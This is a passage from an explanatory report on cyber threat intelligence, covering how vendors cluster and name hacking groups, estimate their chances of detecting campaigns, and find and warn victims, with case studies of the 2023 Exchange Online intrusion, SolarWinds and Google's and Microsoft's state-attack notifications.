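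Public evidence suggests that techniques alone are often a poor way to tell hacking groups apart. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) compared the profiles of groups in two public collections, one of them Malpedia. When it combined the two, fewer than 30% of groups had any behaviour specific to them. After it added further techniques and the software flaws each group had exploited, 64% of groups still had none. Vendors hold more detailed records, so they may do better. Still, a warning that names a group based on techniques alone deserves some suspicion.

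### Merging two actors, or splitting one

An analyst can make two opposite mistakes. She can merge different actors into one cluster, or split one actor between several.

Wrong merges often begin with something the actors have in common, such as exploiting the same software flaw. Google believes that at least four separate clusters were exploiting a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, before SAP fixed it in April 2025. Six more exploited it afterwards, some of them suspected Chinese spies. In a similar case that July, Mandiant found that a suspected Chinese espionage group and a ransomware gang had exploited the same flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint. An analyst who merged clusters based on the flaw alone would have wrongly treated the two as one actor.

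Hackers also buy their tools. Intel 471's *Partners in crime* traced malware called Hermes to a Russian-language criminal forum, where a seller was offering it in Russian and English in mid-2017. The article also describes how TrickBot, a criminal malware family, delivered a backdoor that the security company BAE attributes to North Korea. NTT Security had suggested a link between this activity and a group called TA505, but Intel 471 considers that a mistake.

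One break-in can also involve several actors. Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and pass the access to others, such as ransomware gangs. The median time between the break-in and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware straight away. An analyst could easily mistake two events so close together for the work of one actor.

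Attackers can also use a shared tool as a disguise. The United States imposed sanctions on the criminal group Evil Corp in December 2019. Hackers with origins in that group later adopted LockBit, a ransomware that many gangs use, to get around the sanctions, according to Anvilogic's *Mandiant's Tracks Ransomware Group Lockbit*. To avoid being misled by shared ransomware, Mandiant's analysts cluster intrusions by the servers the attackers use, according to a Mandiant article republished by The Cyber Post.

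Some attackers plant a false flag, a trace meant to point to somebody else. The simplest kind is a borrowed name. In 2026, a group calling itself ShinyHunters, after a well-known extortion gang, claimed a breach at the web hosting company Vercel. The threat analyst Austin Larsen thought it was probably an impostor seeking notoriety. Copying another group's rare malware would be harder but more convincing. A similarity score gives the most weight to this kind of evidence. In the invented example, a stolen copy of the backdoor would produce the same 0.89 as a real match.

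Wrongly merging two actors into one group tends to lead to more wrong merges, because the combined group has the traits of both and so resembles more of the clusters found later. Something like this may have happened to "Winnti", a name that several security companies used for a Chinese group. Collier and Ronis write that the name gradually lost its meaning because the companies used inconsistent methods, formed dubious clusters and did not work together enough.

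One actor's intrusions are split into separate groups when they have too little in common. The BRICKSTORM victims shared no malware file or control domain, but the backdoor's code still linked them. If the hackers had also written a new backdoor for each victim, two of their intrusions might have looked like the pair that scored 0.02.

Even the shared backdoor has not been enough to identify the hackers. Mandiant later attributed a number of its 2025 BRICKSTORM cases to UNC6201, the cluster that also exploited the flaw in Dell's recovery product, rather than to UNC5221. An outsider cannot tell whether the two labels refer to the same team or to separate teams that use the same backdoor.

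Analysts also keep clusters separate while they wait for proof. In the first half of 2025, UNC6040 telephoned employees and talked them into giving it access to company data. The victims later received ransom demands under the ShinyHunters name. Because the demands came so long after the theft, Google tracks the people behind them separately, as UNC6240. Mandiant suspected with high confidence that UNC2970, which sent phishing emails to a US technology company in 2022, was the same as an older North Korean cluster, but it still kept the two separate.

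The attack on the software company SolarWinds shows how long such a separation can last. Hackers hid a backdoor in an update of the company's Orion software. About 18,000 organisations received it, and the hackers went on to exploit roughly 100 of them (Microsoft, 2021). Mandiant published its findings in December 2020 and called the hackers UNC2452. Rumours soon spread that Russia was responsible. Wetzel (2020), in *SolarWinds Attribution*, warned that settling on a culprit before there was evidence would make analysts look only for the behaviour they expected. Mandiant did not merge UNC2452 into APT29, a Russian group it already knew, until about the spring of 2022 (Anvilogic, *SolarWinds Group, UNC2452 Linked to APT29*, 4 May 2022).

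The delay did defenders little harm, since they could already search for UNC2452's traces. Waiting can be more harmful when the evidence is scattered over many small clusters. Collier and Ronis warn that if analysts demand too much proof before merging clusters, customers will struggle to deal with important threats in time. If analysts demand less, they will leave fewer actors split across clusters but merge more clusters that do not belong together.

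Sometimes it isn't obvious whether intrusions are the work of one actor or several. In *Surfacing A Hydra*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Demboski (2024) described an operation by China-aligned hackers whose traces formed several clusters with overlapping servers and accounts. The activity also overlapped with at least six groups that the industry had already named. Demboski compared the hours when each cluster was active to help separate them. She also complained that the industry is too quick to invent a new group when it may only be seeing a new campaign.

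### What a mistake does to a warning

A warning can be useful even if it names the wrong actor. If a vendor tells a company that one of its servers has been connecting to a hacker's machine since March, the company can check this whoever the hacker is. The mistake causes harm through the advice that comes with the warning. For example, when Mandiant notifies a victim and has linked the intrusion to a known group or malware family, it may add an overview of that threat, which will be wrong if the link is wrong.

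If an analyst mistakes spies and a ransomware gang for one actor because both bought the same backdoor, their victims may get the wrong warnings. A law firm with the spies in its network could be warned about the gang. Its staff would protect the backups, look for signs of encryption, find none and relax, while the spies kept reading mail about a client's trade dispute. A factory with the gang in its network could be warned about spies and spend a week working out which designs a foreign government might want, while the gang prepared to encrypt its servers.

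If an analyst puts one actor's intrusions in different clusters, the warning to one victim may leave out what was found at another. Suppose the same hackers have broken into a ministry and its IT contractor. They used two backdoors at both places, but investigators found only one at the ministry and only the other at the contractor. The vendor's warning to the ministry mentions only the first, so the ministry removes that one and the hackers return through the second. If the analyst had connected the intrusions, the vendor could have warned the ministry about both backdoors and searched its other customers for them.

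Splitting also makes it harder to show that a government is involved. Microsoft and Google send their warnings about state hackers only if they believe a state is behind the attack. A cluster with a single victim may not contain enough evidence for that, even if the actor's other intrusions do. The victim might then get an ordinary security alert, which a dissident or diplomat has much less reason to take seriously.

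No vendor named here has published how often it makes either mistake. Doing so would be difficult because hackers rarely confirm who they are.

### Why one group has several names

The Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is Cozy Bear to CrowdStrike and APT29 to Mandiant. Since July 2026 Google has called it ICE RELIC. Microsoft names groups after weather and CrowdStrike names them after animals, with bears for Russia and pandas for China. In Google's new system, the second word stands for the country or type of group. Microsoft's system works the same way:

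| Origin or type | Microsoft | Google since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Blizzard | RELIC |
| China | Typhoon | CASTLE |
| Iran | Sandstorm | ION |
| North Korea | Sleet | NEPTUNE |
| Criminals | Tempest | COMET |
| Still under investigation | Storm and a number | UNC and a number |

Mandiant and Google's older Threat Analysis Group each had their own system for naming hacking groups before they became part of one team. Mandiant called the Russian group that took over the Google Workspace account UNC4057, and the Threat Analysis Group called it COLDRIVER. Google now calls it COLD RELIC. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), the company began by renaming several dozen of the most active groups. It reuses part of an old name where it can and otherwise picks a random word, which an analyst then checks.

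A list of equivalents would resolve differences in naming, but groups whose boundaries differ are much harder to reconcile. One vendor may know a group mainly from phishing emails and another from hacked firewalls. Each forms a cluster from the intrusions it can see, so the two clusters may overlap only in part. Or one vendor may have merged two clusters that another still keeps apart. Vendors also want to reach their own conclusions. Collier and Ronis write that Mandiant reads other companies' research but bases its judgements on its own analysis and data.

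Mandiant wrote in 2026 that Google did not consider UNC5221 to be the same as Silk Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese group, although many people have used the two names interchangeably. A security team that finds UNC5221 in its network and reads up on Silk Typhoon might therefore look for the wrong things.

On 2 June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that they were matching up their names for hacking groups. Their analysts compared what they knew about each group, and the companies published a first list of the groups they both track, with the names each uses. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* stressed that the company was not trying to create a single naming standard.

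CrowdStrike (2025) reported that it and Microsoft had already "deconflicted" more than 80 groups. That term covers more than one kind of result. The analysts established that Microsoft's Secret Blizzard and CrowdStrike's Venomous Bear are the same Russian group. For Volt Typhoon and Vanguard Panda, CrowdStrike claimed only that the analysts had confirmed both as Chinese state-sponsored actors, which does not by itself show that they are the same group. Neither company said in its announcement how many comparisons had ended in disagreement. Microsoft alone was tracking more than 300 groups in 2023, so the first 80 were probably a minority of the total.

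It is less clear who has joined since. Microsoft announced at the start that Google (with Mandiant) and Unit 42 would contribute, while CrowdStrike invited other partners without naming any, as Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) pointed out. The report also noted that Microsoft's list already included some names from Secureworks, another security company. In July 2026, Otto, the editor of the news site CyberScoop, still wrote that Google, Mandiant and Unit 42 had signed on to contribute. When Google announced its own new names that month, it did not mention the joint project, but it promised to keep other vendors' names searchable alongside them.

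## Searching every customer for a trace found at one

Before analysts can compare intrusions, someone has to notice one and identify the traces the hackers left. The vendor can then search for those traces at all its other customers, which is usually much easier.

In a retrospective search, an analyst searches the vendor's stored telemetry for a newly discovered trace. Suppose investigators at a law firm find a backdoor that contacts a particular server. The vendor's analyst first checks how many other customers' machines have contacted that server. If half a million did so last month, the server probably belongs to a popular service and is useless as a trace. If 40 did, she can examine each machine to see which program made the connection and what happened next. A few may belong to researchers testing the malware, but others may belong to real victims and contain further traces, such as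 the address of a second server, which she then searches for too.

### The chance of noticing a campaign

No vendor publishes the figures needed to calculate its chances, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how different the two tasks are.

Let *n* be the number of victims in a campaign, *c* the share of them where the vendor has a working sensor, and *d* the chance that the vendor notices an intrusion at one of those victims without a hint from anyone else. For any one victim, the chance that the vendor has a sensor there and notices the intrusion is *cd*. The chance that it misses all *n* intrusions is (1 − *cd*)ⁿ, so the chance that it notices at least one is

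*1 − (1 − cd)ⁿ.*

If the vendor covers 30% of the victims and notices 2% of the intrusions it covers, it has a 45% chance of discovering a campaign with 100 victims and a 1.8% chance of discovering one with three.

This formula treats every intrusion as a fresh chance for the vendor, unaffected by the others. In practice, hackers often use the same method at many victims, and a method that gets past a sensor once will probably get past it again. Suppose instead that the vendor's sensors can pick up the methods used in one campaign out of five. In those campaigns *d* is 0.1, and in all others it is zero. The average is still 0.02, but for 100 victims the chance of discovery is now

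*0.2 × [1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰] = 0.19.*

| Victims in the campaign | Chance of discovery if every intrusion is a fresh chance | Chance if the sensors miss some methods completely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 9% |
| 100 | 45% | 19% |
| 500 | 95% | 20% |

The last column cannot go above 20%, however many organisations the hackers break into. Adding customers would hardly raise it either. If the vendor doubled its coverage to 60%, its chance of discovering a campaign with 100 victims would rise from 45% to 70% in the middle column, but only from 19% to 20% in the last one. To do better, the vendor would need a different kind of record, or a customer who looks at the same activity in a different way.

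### The chance of finding the other victims

Once the vendor has a trace, it can find a covered victim if the vendor's sensors recorded the trace there and the vendor still has the records, even if the sensors didn't recognise the intrusion as an attack. If *s* is the share of covered victims for which both conditions hold, the vendor can expect to find *n × c × s* victims.

With 100 victims, 30% coverage and an *s* of one half, the search would find 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 victims. Without a trace, the vendor could expect to notice only 100 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.6 of them. The search therefore finds 25 times as many victims with the same customers and sensors.

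The value of *s* depends on how long the vendor keeps its records and on the kind of trace. Suppose the hackers broke into their victims at a steady rate over a year, and the trace appears only on the day of the break-in, as a phishing email would. A vendor that keeps records for 90 days could find it at about a quarter of the victims it covers. But if the trace is a server that the backdoor contacts every day, 90 days of records are enough to find every ongoing intrusion.

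Hackers who use new files and servers for each victim, as the BRICKSTORM hackers did, can bring *s* close to zero for those traces, though not necessarily for a pattern in the code.

The first trace can also come from outside the vendor, for example from a competitor, a government agency or a customer. In 2023, Microsoft got it from a customer.

### The Exchange Online intrusion of 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers read mailboxes at 22 organisations on Exchange Online, the mail service that Microsoft runs for employers. Microsoft didn't notice, even though it ran both the mailboxes and the login system and so had 100% coverage under the formula.

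The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, made up of American officials and private-sector security experts, studied major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. It interviewed 20 organisations for this review, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

When somebody signs in to a Microsoft mailbox, the login system issues a token, a small piece of data that the mail server accepts as proof of the sign-in. Microsoft signs each token with a secret cryptographic key. The hackers, a group linked to China that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a key from 2016 and could make their own tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire this key in March 2021 but never did. The key was meant to work only for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens also let the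 hackers into work mailboxes, giving them access to practically any Exchange Online account in the world.

#### How the State Department noticed

The hackers' first known access was on 15 May. On 15 June, security staff at the US State Department noticed unusual activity in their mail system. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi".

The rule relied on a log that recorded each time an application opened mail, which was available only with a more expensive licence. State had worked out which applications normally opened mail and how they behaved, so that it could spot unusual activity. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity on 16 June could also have been harmless. State's staff rated the alerts as moderately serious, investigated them anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.

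By 19 June, the State Department had confirmed that the hackers had got into six accounts, some belonging to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. It later found seven more, one of them only because investigators had obtained a copy of a server the hackers were renting.

#### How Microsoft found the others

Microsoft recognised the hackers as Storm-0558 from the servers they were using. It at first assumed that they had used stolen passwords or infected devices. It told a British organisation on 19 June and the US Commerce Department on 23 June that they were victims. Microsoft did not yet understand how the hackers were getting in, so it probably found these victims through the servers.

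Following Microsoft's initial advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrongly suspected that the hackers were stealing tokens from phones and other devices. It spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could.

On 26 June, Microsoft discovered that the hackers' tokens had not come from its login system and that somebody had signed them with the 2016 key. It investigated through the night and soon gave the incident its highest level of urgency. (The Board's dates are hard to reconcile here, since it also writes that Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June.)

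The key was an almost perfect trace. Microsoft's own systems stopped signing with it once it was disabled, so anyone still using it had to be an intruder, whereas a connection to an unfamiliar server could come from an innocent user. Microsoft also obtained the program the hackers used to sign their tokens, which helped it focus its log search. The hackers' failed attempts to use the key after it stopped working helped Microsoft establish how much they had been able to reach.

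Microsoft eventually identified 21 victim organisations besides the State Department, and 503 personal accounts linked to the 22 organisations. At least 391 of the accounts were in the United States. The victims abroad included four government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions. The Board concluded that only Microsoft could have identified most of the victims.

#### Why Microsoft missed it

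If each of the 22 organisations had given Microsoft a separate 2% chance of noticing the campaign, Microsoft would have had about a 36% chance of discovering it by itself. But its systems accepted every forged token for the same reason, so 22 victims gave it hardly a better chance than one. The last column of the table shows this situation. The State Department could detect the intrusion because its rule checked which application was opening the mail, regardless of whether the token looked valid.

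CISA later imitated the hackers' method as far as it could without the key, and concluded that they could not have read the mail without leaving entries in the log State used. State's approach might therefore have worked at other victims, but few if any had the log. The Board also heard that few organisations studied this log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult to do so.

Some cloud companies include secret data in their tokens so that they can spot a token made by somebody else. The Board thought Microsoft would probably have stopped or detected the intrusion itself if it had been checking for tokens that did not match its own way of making them. *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (Dhavase, 2025) reports that the Board noted Google, Amazon and Oracle had adopted this kind of protection. A careful attacker might still get past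 it by noticing the secret data and copying it.

#### What the search could not show

The first results of such a search are often incomplete. Microsoft initially told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken its data on 21 June, but later logs showed that they had had access since 6 June. In Britain, Microsoft first reported three affected accounts and then found more victims.

The campaign may also have started before 15 May. Microsoft kept the standard logs for only 30 days, and State raised the alarm 32 days after that date, so the earliest known access is close to the limit of the records. But Microsoft found that the hackers had set up their servers only days before the first malicious activity, which supports a start in May. If they broke into anyone earlier using other servers, those victims may be missing from Microsoft's count.

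Most victims could not run the search themselves. Microsoft switched on fuller logging for them, but it recorded only what happened from then on. When Commerce asked for earlier records, Microsoft provided part of what it had. It could not supply the detailed mail log for that period because it had never collected that log for customers without the more expensive licence.

Microsoft also never found out how the hackers had got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and was still investigating nine months later. It suspected a link to a 2021 break-in, when the same group had used an engineer's account to get into Microsoft's network, but had no direct evidence. The logs it would have needed to trace the theft did not exist. The Board was concerned that nobody could say whether the hackers had taken other keys.

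### SolarWinds

In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, several people noticed something wrong, but for months nobody found a trace they could search for elsewhere.

The Russian hackers had hidden their backdoor in an update of Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to monitor their networks. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) exposed the campaign on 13 December. SolarWinds had unknowingly digitally signed the altered file on 24 March, almost nine months earlier.

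#### The early sightings

The US Department of Justice noticed part of the campaign in late May. Schneier (2023), in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, quotes a WIRED account based on people familiar with the events. The department was trying out Orion on one of its servers when it saw the server communicate with an unfamiliar system on the internet. It asked Mandiant, which FireEye then owned, to determine whether someone had hacked the server. It also brought in Microsoft, though WIRED's sources could not explain why.

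The investigators suspected that the hackers had broken into the server directly, possibly through a flaw in Orion. They asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers found no such flaw. In July the investigators and SolarWinds stopped communicating, still not knowing how the hackers had broken in. The department bought Orion a month later.

At about the same time, the security company Volexity was trying to remove the same hackers from a think tank's network. Volexity's president, Steven Adair, told Satter (2020) that the hackers came back and went straight into the think tank's email, even though it had just changed its passwords (*Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months*). *How Volexity Discovered the SolarWinds Hacking Campaign* (Zetter) dates this encounter to about five months before the campaign became public.

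In a statement that a reader quoted below Schneier's article, Volexity said it had deduced at the time that the infection probably came from the think tank's SolarWinds machine. But it did not know how the hackers had got in, so it felt unable to report the infection to SolarWinds. Somebody had also restarted the affected machines several times before Volexity arrived, which destroyed much of the evidence in their memory. Volexity did not connect the infection to the wider campaign until December.

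A third warning sign reached SolarWinds in October 2020, according to a lawsuit that the American financial regulator, the SEC (2023), brought against the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The sign was an attack on a customer that the complaint calls "Cybersecurity Firm B". Urgent Communications' *SEC charges against SolarWinds CISO send shockwaves through security ranks* (2023) reports the SEC's allegation that Brown and other employees saw similarities with an earlier attack on a US government agency. When the firm asked whether SolarWinds had seen anything like it before, an employee said no. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2023), the employee messaged a colleague that month that he had "lied". These are the regulator's allegations, not court findings.

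#### Why nobody put them together

Noticing a campaign takes two steps, which the formula combines in *d*. Someone has to see something odd, and then investigators have to find a trace that others can search for. In 2020, people saw something odd at least three times before November. If each sighting had an independent one-in-five chance of leading to a usable trace, the chance of getting at least one trace from the three would have been about half.

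But the investigators all faced the same obstacle, so these were not really separate chances. The backdoor was in a file that SolarWinds had signed, and its messages resembled Orion's normal traffic. The Justice Department's investigators were looking for a flaw that hackers could exploit from outside. According to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*, the hackers added their code during the build process, which turns the code engineers write into a finished program. SolarWinds' engineers might therefore have checked their own code carefully and found nothing wrong.

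Many of the traces would also have been useless for finding other victims. FireEye found that the hackers often set up separate servers for each victim. If Mandiant had searched its other customers for such a server after the Justice Department's case, it would have found nothing.

The victims all ran Orion, and every copy of the backdoor first tried to contact the same internet domain. If the Justice Department's server was contacting that domain in May, a search for it in other customers' records could have led to many more organisations. But the server may have been contacting one of the hackers' other machines instead.

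The other was Orion itself. Investigators at the Justice Department and the think tank suspected the Orion server, and Firm B took its questions to SolarWinds. Anyone who knew about all three cases would have had good reason to examine Orion closely. Volexity knew about only one, but SolarWinds had heard from both the Justice Department and Firm B. If the SEC's account is correct, some SolarWinds staff saw a similarity but told a customer they had not.

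#### From one alert to thousands of customers

The breakthrough came in November 2020, when a Mandiant analyst investigated a routine security alert that, Zetter writes in *Sun Stroke*, many others would have ignored. By mid-December, FireEye had found the backdoor and the domain it contacted first. FireEye had also detected the activity at government bodies and companies in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and had notified every victim it knew of.

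Cybersecurity Help lists Mandiant among the companies the campaign affected, along with Microsoft, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. That may have helped Mandiant, because a security company can examine every machine in its own network for as long as it likes, whereas a customer may stop paying for an investigation once the immediate danger seems to have passed.

A search for the altered file or the domain now produced far too many results, because the hackers had exploited only about 100 of the roughly 18,000 organisations that received the backdoor. If all 18,000 had hired investigators, more than 99% would have found an unused backdoor.

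Defenders therefore needed a second search to find the organisations the hackers cared about. When the backdoor looked up the first domain, the answer could direct it to another server, from which the hackers gave it commands. Organisations could check their records of these answers to see whether their copy had been directed to such a server, but those that had kept no records knew only that they had installed the backdoor.

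FireEye also suggested searching for a habit of the hackers, who gave their own servers the names of real computers in the victim's network so that their logins would look familiar. These names showed up in records from companies that scan the whole internet. Each organisation could search those records for the names of its own computers, then check whether the addresses it found appeared in its login records. This worked even though the names and addresses were different for every victim.

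However, a search based on Orion could not find every victim, because victims that had never installed Orion would have no altered file to find. In December, CISA (2020) was investigating other ways the same hackers might have got into networks.

### How hackers respond to being watched

The formula also shows why a careful group might limit itself to a few victims. With 30% coverage and a 2% chance of noticing each covered intrusion, hackers could break into eight organisations and keep the chance of discovery below 5%, but with 100 victims the chance would rise to 45%.

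Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox on Exchange Online but chose 22 organisations. Microsoft believes the group was weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. The group also sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to make its connections look normal. Similarly, FireEye saw the SolarWinds hackers rent servers in the victim's own country.

The SolarWinds hackers tried to avoid security companies' tools. FireEye's analysis found that the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, then checked the machine for antivirus and analysis software. It stayed inactive if it found certain products and tried to disable others.

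Such checks can leave a vendor with fewer sightings than expected for its market share. If malware does nothing on a machine because the vendor's product is running there, that customer is safer for the moment. But the vendor gets no suspicious activity to investigate, and so no trace it could use to find victims that lack the product.

Vendors can also force hackers into mistakes. Storm-0558 had used better-hidden networks of servers before. Microsoft believes that disruption of those networks pushed the group into the simpler setup it used in 2023, which was easier to recognise once the State Department had raised the alarm. When Microsoft closed off the mailboxes, the group almost immediately turned to phishing to get back in, which showed Microsoft that its countermeasure had worked.

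Hackers can find out what a vendor knows more directly by breaking into its systems. On 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds campaign, had broken into its systems. Starting in late November 2023, the hackers tried likely passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account. From there they reached a small share of Microsoft's own mailboxes, including those of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected them on 12 January.

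The investigation indicated that the hackers had first searched for information about Midnight Blizzard itself. Microsoft did not say then what they had found. They could have learned from mail between Microsoft's analysts which of their servers and programs the analysts recognised, and therefore which to replace. They might also have learned which victims Microsoft had already discovered, which would have given them time to hide better in those networks before a warning arrived.

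In January, Microsoft had seen no evidence that the hackers had reached its source code or its customers' systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers were using information from the stolen email to break into other parts of the company and had got into some of its source code repositories.

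## How warnings are sent, and why recipients miss them

When a search turns up another victim, the vendor usually has the name of an account or a machine but still has to reach a person. If the account belongs to a ministry with a contract and a security team, the vendor can call. If it is a retired diplomat's free mailbox, the vendor may have only that email address, and the hackers may be reading everything sent to it.

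In *Improving Private Sector Cyber Victim Notification and Support*, Knake (2025) divides the vendor's task into three steps: getting the victim to notice the warning, to believe it is genuine, and to act on it. He wrote the report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, after discussions with a working group that included people from Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon. Microsoft paid for the research.

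### What a warning can mean

A notice from a vendor can describe three quite different situations, and each calls for a different response.

| What happened | What the recipient should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers targeted the customer | Strengthen the account and expect further attempts | Google's warnings of October 2021 |
| Hackers got into the customer's account or network | Find out what they took and remove them | Microsoft's notice to the US Commerce Department in June 2023 |
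| Hackers broke into the vendor and took the customer's data | Work out what the data revealed, and replace any passwords in it | Microsoft's emails of mid-2024 |

A recipient who mistakes a notice about a blocked phishing email for a report of a break-in may waste a week looking for an intruder. It is worse to read a warning about a real break-in as a notice of a blocked attempt, because the hackers keep their access.

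Vendors' standard warnings do not always make clear whether an attack succeeded. Microsoft sends a nation-state notification both when hackers have targeted a customer and when they have succeeded. In a passage mainly about Russian hackers, Microsoft wrote in October 2021 that 32% of the attacks in its notification data since July 2020 had succeeded, up from 21% the year before. About two-thirds of the attacks since July 2020 had therefore failed, as far as Microsoft could tell.

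Google repeated in 2017 that its own warnings do not necessarily mean a break-in either.

Hackers can also reach a vendor's customers by breaking into the vendor. In the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion, they read customers' mail with a key that belonged to Microsoft. The victims had made no mistake they could correct, so the usual advice about passwords helped them little. They mainly needed to know which messages the hackers had read.

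### Microsoft's nation-state notifications

Microsoft sends a nation-state notification after observing activity it attributes to a state-linked group. The notification can go to an organisation or the holder of a personal account, and is supposed to give the customer the information needed to investigate.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a dedicated Microsoft team prepared an individual notification for each affected person in 2023. In its notifications to organisations, Microsoft named the hackers as Storm-0558 and linked them to China. By contrast, when Microsoft announced its warnings to users in 2015, it said that it would not disclose details about the attackers.

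Some victims were notified individually, but the Board says Microsoft sent emails and other automated messages to other people whose personal accounts the hackers had entered. Microsoft told the FBI that it had also used text messages, emails to recovery addresses (the second address a user gives in case they are locked out) and pop-ups in its authenticator app, which people use to approve logins.

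Microsoft's published counts are old. In the year to July 2019, it notified nearly 10,000 customers, according to Cyware. Of the attacks, 84% targeted organisations and 16% targeted private individuals. In the three years to October 2021, Microsoft delivered more than 20,500 notifications. The two totals can't show whether warnings became more or less frequent, because the first is a count of customers and the second is a count of notifications, and one customer can get several.

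A few large campaigns can also change the totals a lot. The number of Ukrainian customers affected rose from six to more than 1,200 in one year, mostly because of the Russian group behind the SolarWinds campaign. North Korean groups accounted for just over half of all notifications in the last three months of 2020 and mainly targeted personal accounts. Some of them sent phishing emails in bulk and rarely succeeded. A group that breaks into three carefully chosen law firms adds at most three notices to the total, and none if Microsoft doesn't detect the break-ins.

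### Why Google's warnings arrive late

Google often sends its warnings about government-backed attacks in batches to hide how it detects the hackers, so a warning may arrive some time after the attack.

Hackers could test Google's detection by sending a different version of a phishing email every hour to a Gmail account of their own. If a warning appeared a few minutes after the third version, they would know that Google had recognised that one, and they could use the others on real targets. If the warning appeared two weeks later, it could refer to any of the emails they had sent by then.

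In late September 2021, for example, Google detected a phishing campaign by APT28, a group that the FBI and NSA link to Russian military intelligence. Recipients were posting Google's warning on Twitter by 6 October, so it reached them perhaps one to two weeks after the attack. According to The Record's *Google notifies 14,000 Gmail users of targeted APT28 attacks* (2021), the campaign targeted about 14,000 Gmail users and accounted for 86% of the October batch of warnings. That puts the whole batch at about 16,300, more than Google sent in the third quarter of 2019.

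Google had blocked all of the emails. Huntley, the head of the Google team, wrote that "these warnings indicate targeting NOT compromise." He added that activists, journalists and government officials should not be surprised to get one, because some government would probably try to send them something at some point.

A delayed warning does little harm if the phishing email never reached the inbox. It would do much more if the hackers were already reading the user's mail, since they could read more of it each day. In its 2017 explanation, Google did not say whether it warns users immediately in that case.

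Google also said in 2017 that it never tells users which government it suspects, and that different attackers may have targeted people warned in the same batch. In 2021, Huntley told reporters that APT28 was behind the large campaign. Only recipients who read the news could work out that there was an 86% chance their warning was about APT28.

The alert's text was fairly general. It included the statistic that government-backed phishing happened to fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users and advice to keep Microsoft Word up to date, according to Riley in *Google blames suspected Russian hacking group for targeting 14,000 Gmail users*. Gmail has more than a billion users, so 0.1% could still mean over a million people.

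Some recipients noticed and believed the warning. One joked that her posts about nuclear power were so good that a foreign government wanted to read her emails. Barton Gellman, a journalist at The Atlantic, wrote that he had received such warnings before, and that a colleague had got one a few hours earlier. Both already used Google's Advanced Protection, its strictest security settings, so they could do little more. People who overlook a warning do not post about it, so these reactions cannot show how many of the 14,000 missed theirs.

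### The victims of 2023

After the US State Department's alert led Microsoft to the other victims of the Exchange Online intrusion, Microsoft and several governments separately tried to reach them. Government agencies could not contact every victim because they did not have the names. Law and contracts limited what Microsoft could tell the agencies without the victims' consent.

Some of the personal accounts belonged to government employees. Microsoft initially could not name them to their employers and recommended that the government obtain a warrant. On 10 July it gave the FBI a list of affected accounts with information about their owners. By 25 July the FBI had identified nearly all of them and begun arranging to notify the officials whose information seemed most sensitive. Knake writes that more than a month passed after Microsoft's first notices before federal agencies had helped to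 reach the victims.

The FBI then discovered that some victims did not know about the intrusion because they had ignored Microsoft's messages as possible spam. It decided to notify every owner it had identified, with the help of its field offices and other departments. Each victim received an official security advisory and a copy of Microsoft's article about Storm-0558.

#### A congressman's strange email

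Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, sits on the House Armed Services Committee and belongs to the Taiwan Caucus. The first message he noticed from Microsoft was an email asking him to change his password. He thought it looked odd and might be fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed his password directly, as security trainers recommend.

About a month later the FBI told him that hackers had got into his personal email. It assured him that his devices were secure and that he had done nothing wrong, because the intrusion had come through Microsoft. At some point Microsoft sent him a second email with more details, saying it believed the hackers had timed the intrusion around visits to China by two members of the US cabinet.

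Bacon did everything Microsoft's first email asked, but this helped him very little because the hackers were using Microsoft's key and had never needed his password.

The case also resembles the unexplained Hotmail resets of 2011, but in 2023 Microsoft had a policy of explaining. It eventually gave Bacon an explanation, after the FBI had already told him.

#### Britain

From 4 to 14 July, Microsoft sent notifications to 63 high-profile people in Britain whom the hackers had targeted or compromised. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre worried that some recipients would ignore them, even though the intrusion was widely reported at the time. It briefed the most sensitive victims personally and asked them what the hackers might have found in their email. It first had to identify these people, which the Cyber Safety Review Board called difficult and time-consuming.

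Microsoft could also have communicated better with some of its organisational customers. It named the Commerce Department as a victim in its first article about the intrusion, published on 11 July, without telling the department beforehand.

Neither the Board nor Knake gives the share of victims who missed or ignored a notice. The Board refers to "some victims", which Knake restates as "a significant number". The share could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half, so it is hard to judge whether Microsoft's notices mostly worked.

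### The emails of 2024

A year later, Microsoft had to warn customers about a break-in at Microsoft itself. The Russian group Midnight Blizzard had stolen mail from its corporate accounts, including correspondence with customers. In late June, more than five months after detecting the hackers, Microsoft was still notifying customers, some for the first time, according to a company statement quoted by Bitdefender.

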